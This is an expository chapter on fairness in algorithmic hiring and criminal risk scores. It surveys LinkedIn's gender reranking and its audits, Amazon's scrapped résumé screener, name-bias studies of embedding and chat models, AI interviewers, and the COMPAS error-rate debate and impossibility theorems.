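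Because the rule rounds down the minimum number of women, it doesn't require any in the first nine places when the pool is 10% women. For Singh and Joachims's six applicants, the rule alternates men and women, starting with a man, which raises women's average exposure from 55% of men's to 75%.

Geyik and colleagues reorder the list at the end instead of retraining the model that produces the scores. They found this easier, partly because proxies for sex are hard to remove, and partly because LinkedIn applies further rules after scoring, such as dropping the recruiter's own colleagues. Reordering at the end also works with whatever model the company uses next.

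### The live test

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave the reordered lists to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters. The share of searches that met the minimum for both sexes rose from 33% to 95%. LinkedIn also measured skew,

skew = ln(group's share of the top k / group's target share),

which is zero when the two shares match. In the invented list, sorting by score puts one woman in the top five where the target is two, so women's skew is ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69. In the live test, the average skew for the worse-off sex in the top 100 went from −0.259 to −0.011. In plainer terms, that sex had been getting about 77% of its expected places and now got about 99%.

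The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the method to all its recruiters worldwide.

The test is good evidence that recruiters would not get worse lists. Scores near the top of a large pool are probably so close together that changing the order hardly affects the quality of the list, as in Singh and Joachims's example. But the message counts are totals, so they cannot show whether women received a larger share of the messages, let alone of the jobs.

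Other job sites did less. Monster, a large site, told MIT Technology Review (2021) that it did not correct its recommendations the way LinkedIn did. It tried to attract users from varied backgrounds and relied on employers to say whether the candidates it sent them were representative. CareerBuilder focused on the wording of employers' job postings.

### What audits of hiring sites found

Outsiders had already examined both of those sites, along with Indeed. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, collected search results for 35 job titles in 20 American cities, covering about 855,000 candidates. They inferred sex from names and compared men and women with similar job titles, education, experience and other attributes. The paper's supplement reports 12 versions of the comparison. Men ranked slightly higher in all 12, and the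 difference was statistically significant in 11.

The effect is small. If a woman ranks 50th, a man with the same visible features would rank between about half a place and two and a half places higher. Chen and colleagues also found that the sites did not use candidates' inferred sex as a direct input, so the gap presumably came from differences between men's and women's résumés that the researchers had not measured. Half a place would rarely determine whether someone gets an interview, but the effect adds up over hundreds of thousands of searches.

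On freelance sites, bias can also come from customers, who see workers' photographs and leave reviews. For *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected about 13,500 profiles from TaskRabbit, where people hire others for errands and housework, and Fiverr, which sells online work such as logo design. People labelled each worker's sex and race from the profile picture. On both sites, workers who looked Black had lower ratings than comparable workers who looked white, and on Fiverr they also had 38% fewer reviews.

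Search rankings on TaskRabbit also differed by race and sex. White women and Black men ranked lower than white men with similar records, while Black women ranked higher. According to Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*, white men's average position on a page of 15 was 6.5 and Black men's was 7.4. The pattern also varied by city. Hannák and colleagues found no clear connection between the number of reviews and rank after accounting for other factors, which weakens the explanation that prejudiced reviews affected the ranking. They suspected that the program might be learning from customers' clicks in each city, or ranking workers with bad reviews much lower, but they could not check.

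Balancing by gender alone, LinkedIn's method would not have fixed this, because Black women and Black men were on opposite sides of the average. The rule can handle combinations such as "Black women". But two sexes and two races make four groups, and Geyik and colleagues proved that their greedy algorithm can fail to meet a group's minimum when there are four or more groups. They offered a slower alternative that always meets the minimums. LinkedIn used the greedy version and balanced only by gender.

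Behzad and colleagues were the first outsiders to check LinkedIn's recruiter search, in early 2025. They paid for the cheaper version of the tool and copied the rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. In nearly every search for which they could see the whole pool, women were under-represented among the first 25 candidates. The gap had almost disappeared somewhere between the 75th and 100th candidates. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women in the top 25 or top 50 were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of that group.

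Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still reorders its lists by sex but that the correction works poorly at the top. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because six of their eight most complete searches had pools of fewer than 200 people, and any list comes to resemble its pool towards the end, with or without a correction. The second is better supported, because the shortfall of women at the top remained after they allowed for the fact that three places cannot be exactly 40% female. LinkedIn's rounding rule may account for some of this shortfall, since a list can satisfy the rule even if women always appear as late as it allows.

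### Objections to moving people up

The rule is a quota, as its critics would say, because it sets a minimum number for each group. But it only governs who appears, and the recruiter is still free to choose. Everyone it moves up already meets the requirements that the recruiter typed in. Geyik and colleagues defend it by arguing that the top results should represent the qualified pool. This is persuasive when the scores of M4 and W1 differ by 0.02, which is too little to separate them reliably, and less persuasive when the difference is large and the model has a good record, though M4 loses something in both cases.

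That defence also depends heavily on what "qualified" means. LinkedIn counts anyone who matches the search as qualified, so a recruiter who asks for ten unbroken years of experience gets a pool with fewer mothers, and the rule reproduces that lower share in the ranking.

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race or sex. It is unclear whether a list of search results counts as such a test, and Behzad and colleagues note wider uncertainty about how hiring law applies to online tools. European law seems more accommodating at this stage of hiring. In *Badeck* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German state's rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented.

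LinkedIn has become more cautious about using sex as an input. According to Behzad and colleagues, a framework it published in 2023 favours fixes that need no demographic data and allows others only with a justification. The framework also describes "diversity nudges", which alert recruiters when a group is scarce in the results and suggest looser filters. A nudge avoids the quota objection because the recruiter decides what to do. Behzad and colleagues saw no nudges in their searches.

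A company that does not know its members' sex or race has to guess. Behzad and colleagues' labels for sex, based mostly on first names, agreed with hand labels 95% of the time, though they had no category for people who are neither men nor women. Labels for race agreed 72% of the time, even with just two categories, "white" and "other". Suppose that 30% of a pool belongs to a minority and a program labels 72% of each group correctly. Only about half of the people it labels as minority, and therefore moves up, would belong to the minority. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) is among the papers on rankings that allow for such errors. The errors for sex are probably tolerable. LinkedIn uses its estimates of race to measure gaps in aggregate and then discards them, which seems the right use for guesses this rough.

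Finally, recruiters may see a balanced list and still pick men. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), participants chose four of eight candidates to recommend, while the researchers varied the share of women and swapped the names and pronouns on otherwise identical profiles. A balanced slate corrected the bias in some professions but made no difference in others, where people's own preferences were too strong. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2021), 1,079 people chose whom to hire for moving, event staffing and shopping from lists ordered by different algorithms. Fairer lists helped minority candidates, but how much depended on the job and the candidates' profiles. Participants also applied their own ideas of fairness. They were online volunteers who weren't hiring for a real company, so the size of the effect may not carry over to recruiters. Reordering the list still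 deals with part of the problem, because recruiters cannot choose candidates they never see.

### Rankers built on language models

LinkedIn has since moved towards language models. Its Hiring Assistant turns a recruiter's job description into a list of requirements, then finds and assesses candidates. LinkedIn introduced it in 2024 and offered it to English-speaking customers worldwide in 2025. In January 2025, LinkedIn's researchers described 360Brew, a model with 150 billion parameters that reads information about members as text and handles more than 30 prediction tasks that usually need separate models.

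The order in which candidates are presented also affects which one a language model prefers. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked for the better candidate. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time, although the qualifications were balanced between the sexes. They chose whichever candidate came first in the request more than 60% of the time. An employer can reduce this position bias by shuffling the résumés and asking several times.

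LinkedIn's final reordering step still works, since it needs only an ordered list and a group label for each person. Equity of attention may even require less sacrifice in ranking quality. Language models tend to give round scores, so many applicants tie, and Biega and colleagues' method can rotate tied applicants with no loss of quality.

The target is harder to apply to a language model. LinkedIn's rule aims for the share of women among members who match the search, and a search with filters has a definite set of matches. A language model judges how well each profile fits a description, and the fit declines gradually, so somebody has to decide where the qualified pool ends before counting the women in it. The rule also has little effect when an assistant recommends only five people. In a pool that is 20% women, it requires one woman, and she can be fifth. The exposure curve also doesn't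 describe the attention of a recruiter who reads a written case for each candidate, because a warm paragraph in fourth place may attract more attention than a dull one in first.

Behzad and colleagues' audit method does not depend on which model produces the list, but an assistant's list also depends on what the recruiter has told the assistant. An auditor would want to plant pairs of test profiles that differ only in the name, to separate the effect of a candidate's sex from everything else. When Behzad and colleagues tried to create artificial profiles on LinkedIn, its spam detection and identity checks hindered them. They have asked LinkedIn to let researchers create test accounts that real recruiters would never see.

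## Amazon's résumé screener and its successors: learning from past hires

At Amazon the problem was the model's scores themselves, whereas LinkedIn's engineers had accepted their model's scores and reordered the list. In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, to write software that would pick out the best résumés. One person who knew the project described the ideal as an engine that takes in 100 résumés and returns the five people to hire. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Nearly everything publicly known about the project comes from five people who spoke anonymously to Reuters for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018).

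### What Reuters reported and what Amazon disputed

The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job or location, and trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, the way shoppers rate products. The team also wanted the software to search the web for people worth recruiting.

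By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the sources said the models might still sort people by sex in other ways.

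Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and the sources described the results as almost random. Executives lost hope for the project. So the story does not show that Amazon gave up an effective tool because it was unfair, and nobody knows whether the company would have kept a biased tool that worked.

Amazon and the sources differ on whether recruiters used the tool. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". It did not elaborate or dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if Amazon meant "evaluate" narrowly. Seeing the recommendations could still have influenced recruiters, since people often follow recommendations they are free to ignore,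 but no public evidence shows that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

### Where the preference came from

Before anyone outside Amazon knew of the tool, Barocas and Selbst had warned that discrimination can enter unintentionally through the target variable, the labels on past cases or the features.

The Reuters account does not give Amazon's target variable, which is an important omission. A shortage of women among the applicants does not by itself produce a penalty, although Reuters traced the bias to most of the résumés having come from men. Suppose 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied, and the firm hired a tenth of each. The word "women's" appeared on 200 of the women's résumés, and 20 of those women were hired. Their hiring rate was 10%, the same as everyone else's, so a program trained to predict hiring would give the word no weight.

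A program that looks for résumés resembling those of the 1,000 people hired would instead count the word as a departure from the pattern, because only 20 of those résumés, or 2%, contain it. Goodman reads the case roughly this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, arguing that software that searches for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Alternatively, Amazon's recruiters may have hired women at a lower rate, and a program predicting hiring would then learn the penalty too. The published facts fit either explanation, but the two call for different repairs. A firm can fix a resemblance search by changing its target, but no change to the program removes prejudice from the labels.

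The choice of features made things worse. Dastin's sources said the models learned to give little weight to skills that most technical applicants had, such as writing various kinds of code. This makes statistical sense, since a skill everyone lists cannot separate one applicant from another. But the remaining features are largely phrasing and background, and men and women differ in both. A 2016 lecture, *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)*, lists "type III error", a correct answer to the wrong question, among the hazards of choosing a target. A model that is meant to find good engineers but instead detects how Amazon's past engineers wrote is an example of this error.

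Neutralising "women's" leaves roughly 50,000 other terms. Any of them may be a weak proxy for sex, and no engineer can check them all and remove the suspicious ones.

### How American law would have treated it

No one at Amazon told the models to favor men, so a claim of direct discrimination would have been difficult to make, at least until 2015, when the company learned that they did. A claim of indirect discrimination avoids that problem, but applicants can bring one only if they know that software played a part, and the civil rights lawyer Rachel Goodman told Reuters that they might never find out.

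If a case had reached court, Amazon could hardly have defended nearly random recommendations as related to the job. The law could therefore have dealt with this tool if anyone had discovered it. An accurate program that rejects more women is still a harder case.

Barocas and Selbst trace that difficulty to two theories of what discrimination law is for. Under the anticlassification theory, its purpose is to stop employers from treating people according to their group, while under the antisubordination theory it is to end the lower standing of some groups. For most of the history of Title VII, judges could avoid choosing between the theories because removing prejudice served both aims. They have to choose when an accurate model is trained on data from an unequal world. Withholding applicants' sex from the model satisfies anticlassification but may leave the inequality in place. Adjusting the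 model until women do as well as men satisfies antisubordination, but someone has to take sex into account to do it. Barocas and Selbst conclude that even the best efforts to stamp out prejudice will not be enough.

### What vendors claimed and what they could show

Many employers buy screening software from a vendor. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) started with a list of 322 recruiting companies and found 18 that sold algorithmic assessments of applicants and described them in enough detail to study. In April 2019 they reviewed each company's website, including its reports and webinars. Eleven vendors used questionnaires, six analysed video interviews, and six had applicants play games.

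Eight vendors built models from data on the client's own past and current employees, and generally let the client choose what to predict, such as sales, performance reviews or how long people stay. As in the hiring example, the data did not include applicants the client had rejected.

Claims about fairness were common and mostly vague. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, seven discussed legal compliance or unequal results for groups, and three mentioned the four-fifths guideline. The vendor Knockri said its AI was unbiased because its database ensured that there was no benchmark for an ideal candidate. Evidence that the products worked was scarcer. Most websites did not make clear whether the vendor had validated its assessments by checking that scores were related to performance at work. Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies of its personality test, but nothing similar for the algorithm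 that recommended people on "culture fit". Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that some vendors may have done more in private.

Several vendors repaired their models more systematically than Amazon did. After building a model, they compared selection rates between groups. If the rates were too far apart, they weakened or removed the features most closely correlated with the protected trait, then tested again. This method catches proxies nobody would have thought of, because it starts from the model's selection rates.

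It also has a legal side effect. Federal guidelines from 1978 require an employer to validate a selection procedure only if the procedure has a disparate impact. A vendor that keeps every group above four-fifths therefore spares its clients the need to prove that the assessment measures anything. Software that picked applicants at random would pass. Raghavan and colleagues also noticed pressure in the other direction: since an adjustment of this kind is cheap and often costs little accuracy, a court might hold an employer liable for not making it. (Title VII puts the responsibility on employers, and the lawsuit against Workday is about whether a vendor can share it.)

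### Changing only the name

An LLM that grades résumés has not learned from the employer's past hires, so Amazon's explanation no longer applies. But names, colleges and occupations occur together in its training text. To find out whether these associations affect its judgments, researchers used a test economists had designed for human recruiters.

In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under names typical of either white or Black Americans. They assigned the names at random, so a difference in replies had to come from the names. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with white names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the test in 2022 with about 83,000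 applications to 108 very large companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

Software can be tested for name bias more directly than recruiters can. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so economists compare average responses across many employers. A model can score each copy separately, and any difference between the scores is due to the name.

### White names ahead

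The best-known result unfavourable to Black applicants comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested embedding models, a kind of language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A screener built this way converts the job description *d* and each résumé *r*, scales the lists to the same length, and multiplies them entry by entry:

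similarity(r, d) = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃ + …

The résumés with the highest totals go to the recruiter. Wilson and Caliskan put 120 names on more than 500 real résumés, matched them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, and took the top 10% for each job from each of three models. They then tested whether each group appeared in the top 10% as often as expected if names made no difference. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had one in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In comparisons between Black men and white men, white men were favored in every test.

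These percentages are shares of tests, so 85% does not mean that a white applicant was 85% more likely to get through. A small but consistent advantage would give the same percentage as a large one. Small advantages still matter here, because a résumé from the right occupation scored on average only 0.044 higher than one from a wrong occupation.

The result depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to match the proportions of the two groups in the American population. When they used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. So the models may have been affected more by the rarity of the names than by race. Many Black applicants would still be at a disadvantage, because their names are rarer,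 but the discrimination would be indirect, and it would also affect white applicants with unusual names.

### Black and female names ahead

Chat models have mostly shown the opposite bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether to interview a candidate, and always included an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare request, the gap between groups was close to zero, as earlier researchers had found. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for the open model Mistral Small, and the three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.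 Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and the largest gap was 12 points.

Meta's talk of welcoming "people from all backgrounds" does not seem to have caused the gap, which stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed all such phrases. Asking the models to reason before answering made the gap disappear, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

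They also ran a test that in effect repeated what happened at Amazon with the two women's colleges. They took the names off the résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but a correction for race reduced the gap, which suggests that race explained at least part of it. Removing names, the usual precaution, would therefore not be enough to prevent racial bias.

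Amazon's engineers could at least see which terms lowered a score. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or sex and found none, even in 63 cases where changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision. The models produced ordinary professional reasons for both decisions, so an employer who keeps these explanations has very little evidence in them of fair treatment.

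Their own remedy works inside the model. As a model reads, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, *v*. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and the difference between the averages gave a direction, *u*, that tracks race. They then moved every list to the midpoint *b* along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If a name typical of Black applicants is at 3 along the direction and one typical of white applicants is at 1, both move to 2, and the rest of the list does not change. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, usually below 1, while scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. This repair is better than deleting words because it also worked on the colleges, which the researchers had not used to find the direction. But it needs access to the model's internal numbers, so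 an employer who rents a commercial model cannot apply it.

Gao and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 14 chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model answered "yes" or "no" for each candidate in 24,024 pairs applying for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a white name and the other a Black name. The gap is the percentage of white names accepted minus the percentage of Black names accepted, and likewise for men and women.

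| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Only pairs with different answers say anything about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, and treated the other 94% of pairs alike. The usual test for such data is

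χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186,

where anything above 11 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white or male names. The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.01 points for Black names, in Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.80 points for women's names, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure.

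Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which teaches a model how to behave, at first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then brought models close to neutral. That is plausible, but the early end of the trend is a single model. The panel also includes only the cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each model was given a job title without a full description. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that larger models in longer conversations may behave differently.

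Title VII protects white and male applicants too, and the employer here did not choose the preference for Black and female applicants and has no way of knowing its size. Some readers may still welcome the preference as a counterweight to human recruiters' bias.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of model explains much of the difference in results. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which had learned to place related texts close together but had not been trained to refuse discriminatory requests. Developers do train chat models to refuse them, and this training may well push some models past neutrality into favoring Black or female names. The instruction not to discriminate cannot be the whole reason, since Gao and colleagues gave no such instruction and still found that Black and female names were slightly favored.

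Whether a test detects bias also depends on the task. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only for candidates near the cutoff, so a model that accepts or rejects almost everyone will look fair. When Karvonen and Marks asked Claude 4 Sonnet to accept only the top 10% of candidates, it rejected nearly all of them, and they had to use an older version for that test. Ranking avoids this problem because even a small difference in score can change a candidate's position.

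The wording of the request also affects the results. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that models often favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the order of the groups changed with the prompt template. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a résumé with no name as a control, which revealed effects that a comparison of two names would have missed. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate for a fraud job lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. One Claude model scored a well-qualified human resources candidate higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name.

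More recent work has not settled the matter. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit from November, cites a large experiment in which women's names scored higher and Black men's names lower. It also cites a preregistered audit, one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance, in which ties and the order of the candidates mattered about as much as race or sex. In India, one study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another, which changed only the names in interview transcripts, found no significant effect. The large pro-white bias of 2023 does not seem typical of newer chat models. But an employer cannot infer much about its own screener from a published average, and would have to test the model with its own instructions and vacancies.

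### Résumés that a model wrote

Amazon's models rewarded a style of writing that used words like "executed" and "captured". LLMs seem to favor their own style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common. They had several models write a new opening summary, in which applicants describe themselves, for each résumé. The models did not see the original summary when writing. Each model then compared its own version with the human one, in random order, and picked the stronger.

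A machine-written summary may be better than the alternative, so Xu and colleagues controlled for length, tone, vocabulary and closeness to the rest of the résumé, and separately had people judge a sample of pairs. They define the bias as the chance that a model picks its own text minus the chance that it picks the other, at equal quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% in the major models. At 82%, a model picks its own version 91 times in 100.

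The preference was much less consistent between a model's own summaries and those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o did not reliably do so. The bias therefore mainly harms people who write their own résumés. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own. The differences were largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

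The simulation probably overstates the effect in real hiring, because the models saw only the summaries, and a full résumé contains facts that might outweigh them. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. No discrimination law protects people who write their own résumés, and a check of selection rates by race and sex would reveal the bias only if some groups use LLMs less than others.

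### Evidence for automated hiring

Amazon's tool looked backwards, and an algorithm need not. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman's *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) treats each interview as a chance to learn as well as a chance to hire. Their program adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted quality of an applicant:

value = estimate + 1.96 × standard error.

The fourth and fifth of the ten applicants for the analyst's job have scores of 0.38 and 0.37. If the firm has records of about 260 people like the fourth but only 23 like the fifth, the standard errors are roughly 0.03 and 0.10. Adding a bonus of two standard errors raises the scores to 0.44 and 0.57, so the fifth applicant gets the interview. The firm records the result, which reduces the uncertainty and therefore the bonus for similar applicants. If people like the fifth turn out to be poor candidates, the program stops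 choosing them. A firm that had hired few women for technical jobs would interview more of them for a while, because it knew less about them.

Li, Raymond and Bergman tried this on a large company's records of recruitment for professional jobs. The program selected a more diverse group of applicants than the company's own screeners did, and those applicants were more likely to be hired. A conventional program trained on the same records also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Both programs still judged applicants' quality by whether the company's interviewers said yes, so the method can correct for the firm's inexperience with kinds of applicants it has never tried, but not for its interviewers' prejudices.

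The problem may be the résumé itself. *Better Together* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with about 37,000 applicants, in which those selected after an AI-assisted interview passed the final round at a rate 20 percentage points higher than those selected from résumés.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest field experiment, which also concerns interviews. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed a first check spoke to a human recruiter, spoke to an AI voice agent that told them it was an AI, or chose between the two. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire, using the interview and a standardised test.

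The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, but 9.73% of the applicants it interviewed got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those whom people interviewed. This is the "12% increase" reported in headlines, or about one more offer per hundred applicants. The share of applicants who started the job also rose by 18%, and the share still there after a month by 17%, which suggests that recruiters had not simply become more lenient. In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. They attribute the gains to consistency, since the AI's interviews varied less from one applicant to the next and drew out more of the information that recruiters use.

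Reports of discrimination by sex fell from 5.98% to 3.30% among applicants who answered a survey. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer, and they had lower average test scores than those who picked a person. But 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

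The experiment covers one company and one kind of work, in which speaking well on the telephone is much of the job. Elsewhere, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns, a fluent AI interviewer might reward a way of talking unrelated to performance. The paper on the experiment discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended. The result is good evidence for letting software ask the questions but much weaker evidence for letting it score the answers, because recruiters did all the scoring, and when the AI had done the interview they relied less on their interview scores and more on the language test.

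## Risk scores in criminal courts: why measures of fairness conflict

Employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have done the job, but courts can check whether the police arrested a released defendant again. Researchers could therefore compare the risk scores used in American courts with what happened afterwards. They found a conflict between two reasonable definitions of fairness, and better programming cannot remove it.

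The score at issue was COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The American company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998, and it had been used to assess more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Its questionnaire has 137 items, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that the questions cover earlier arrests, parents in prison, friends who take drugs, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. None of them is about race. The program scores the person's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

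Northpointe meant the COMPAS score mainly for deciding on treatment and supervision, but judges saw it too. In 2013 Paul Zilly was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal that recommended a year in the county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, called the result "about as bad as it could be", and imposed two years in state prison instead. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said this would probably have been the original sentence without the score.

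### Broward County

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept only those scored before trial and looked up their later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines rearrest as being booked into jail for a new offence within two years, not counting traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The comparison of errors covers 7,214 people and treats every score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

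| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: labelled low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled lower risk. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

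In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used the same data to show that the gap persists when the cut-off for higher risk is raised from 5, which some critics considered too low, to 8. Criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

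ProPublica did make one significant mistake, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified. ProPublica dropped people it had not followed for two years unless they had been rearrested, so its sample overstates the rearrest rate by about a quarter. This inflates the second and last rows of the table but hardly affects the two error rates.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had compared the wrong figures. About six in ten people labelled higher risk were rearrested, whether they were Black or white, so the label meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Other researchers defended COMPAS using a closely related measure, calibration, which requires that a given score mean the same chance of the outcome in every group. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated. ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct.

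### Why both could be right

Chouldechova's explanation is a formula that holds for any method of sorting people into "higher risk" and "low risk":

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who are rearrested. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled higher risk who are rearrested. FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate, as in the table.

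An example shows where the formula comes from. A program labels people in two groups of 1,000 as higher or lower risk. In both groups, 60% of the people it labels higher risk are rearrested (PPV = 0.6), and it labels 40% of those who are rearrested lower risk (FNR = 0.4). The groups differ only in their rearrest rates, which are 50% and 30%.

In the group with the 50% rate, 500 people will be rearrested, and the program labels 300 of them higher risk. Since those 300 have to make up 60% of everyone it labels higher risk, it must label 500 people in all, including 200 who will not be rearrested. The false positive rate is therefore 40%, because 500 people in this group will not be rearrested. In the other group, 300 people will be rearrested, and the program labels 180 of them higher risk. It labels 300 people in all, so 120 of the labels are wrong. Since 700 people in this group will not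 be rearrested, the false positive rate is about 17%.

The gap would appear even if the program were free of prejudice. In Broward County, different rearrest rates account for most of it. If white defendants had had the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate under the formula would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

The gap has consequences if a higher score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose sentencing guidelines allow 12 to 24 months, and a judge gives the maximum to everyone labelled higher risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would then serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants (12 × (0.45 − 0.23)).

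### The general theorem

Chouldechova's formula concerns a two-way label, and a different choice of score might seem to offer a way out. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They considered scores that state a probability, and three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 are rearrested, whichever group they belong to.
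- People who will not be rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will be rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together in only two cases. Either the program predicts perfectly, or the two groups have the same base rate.

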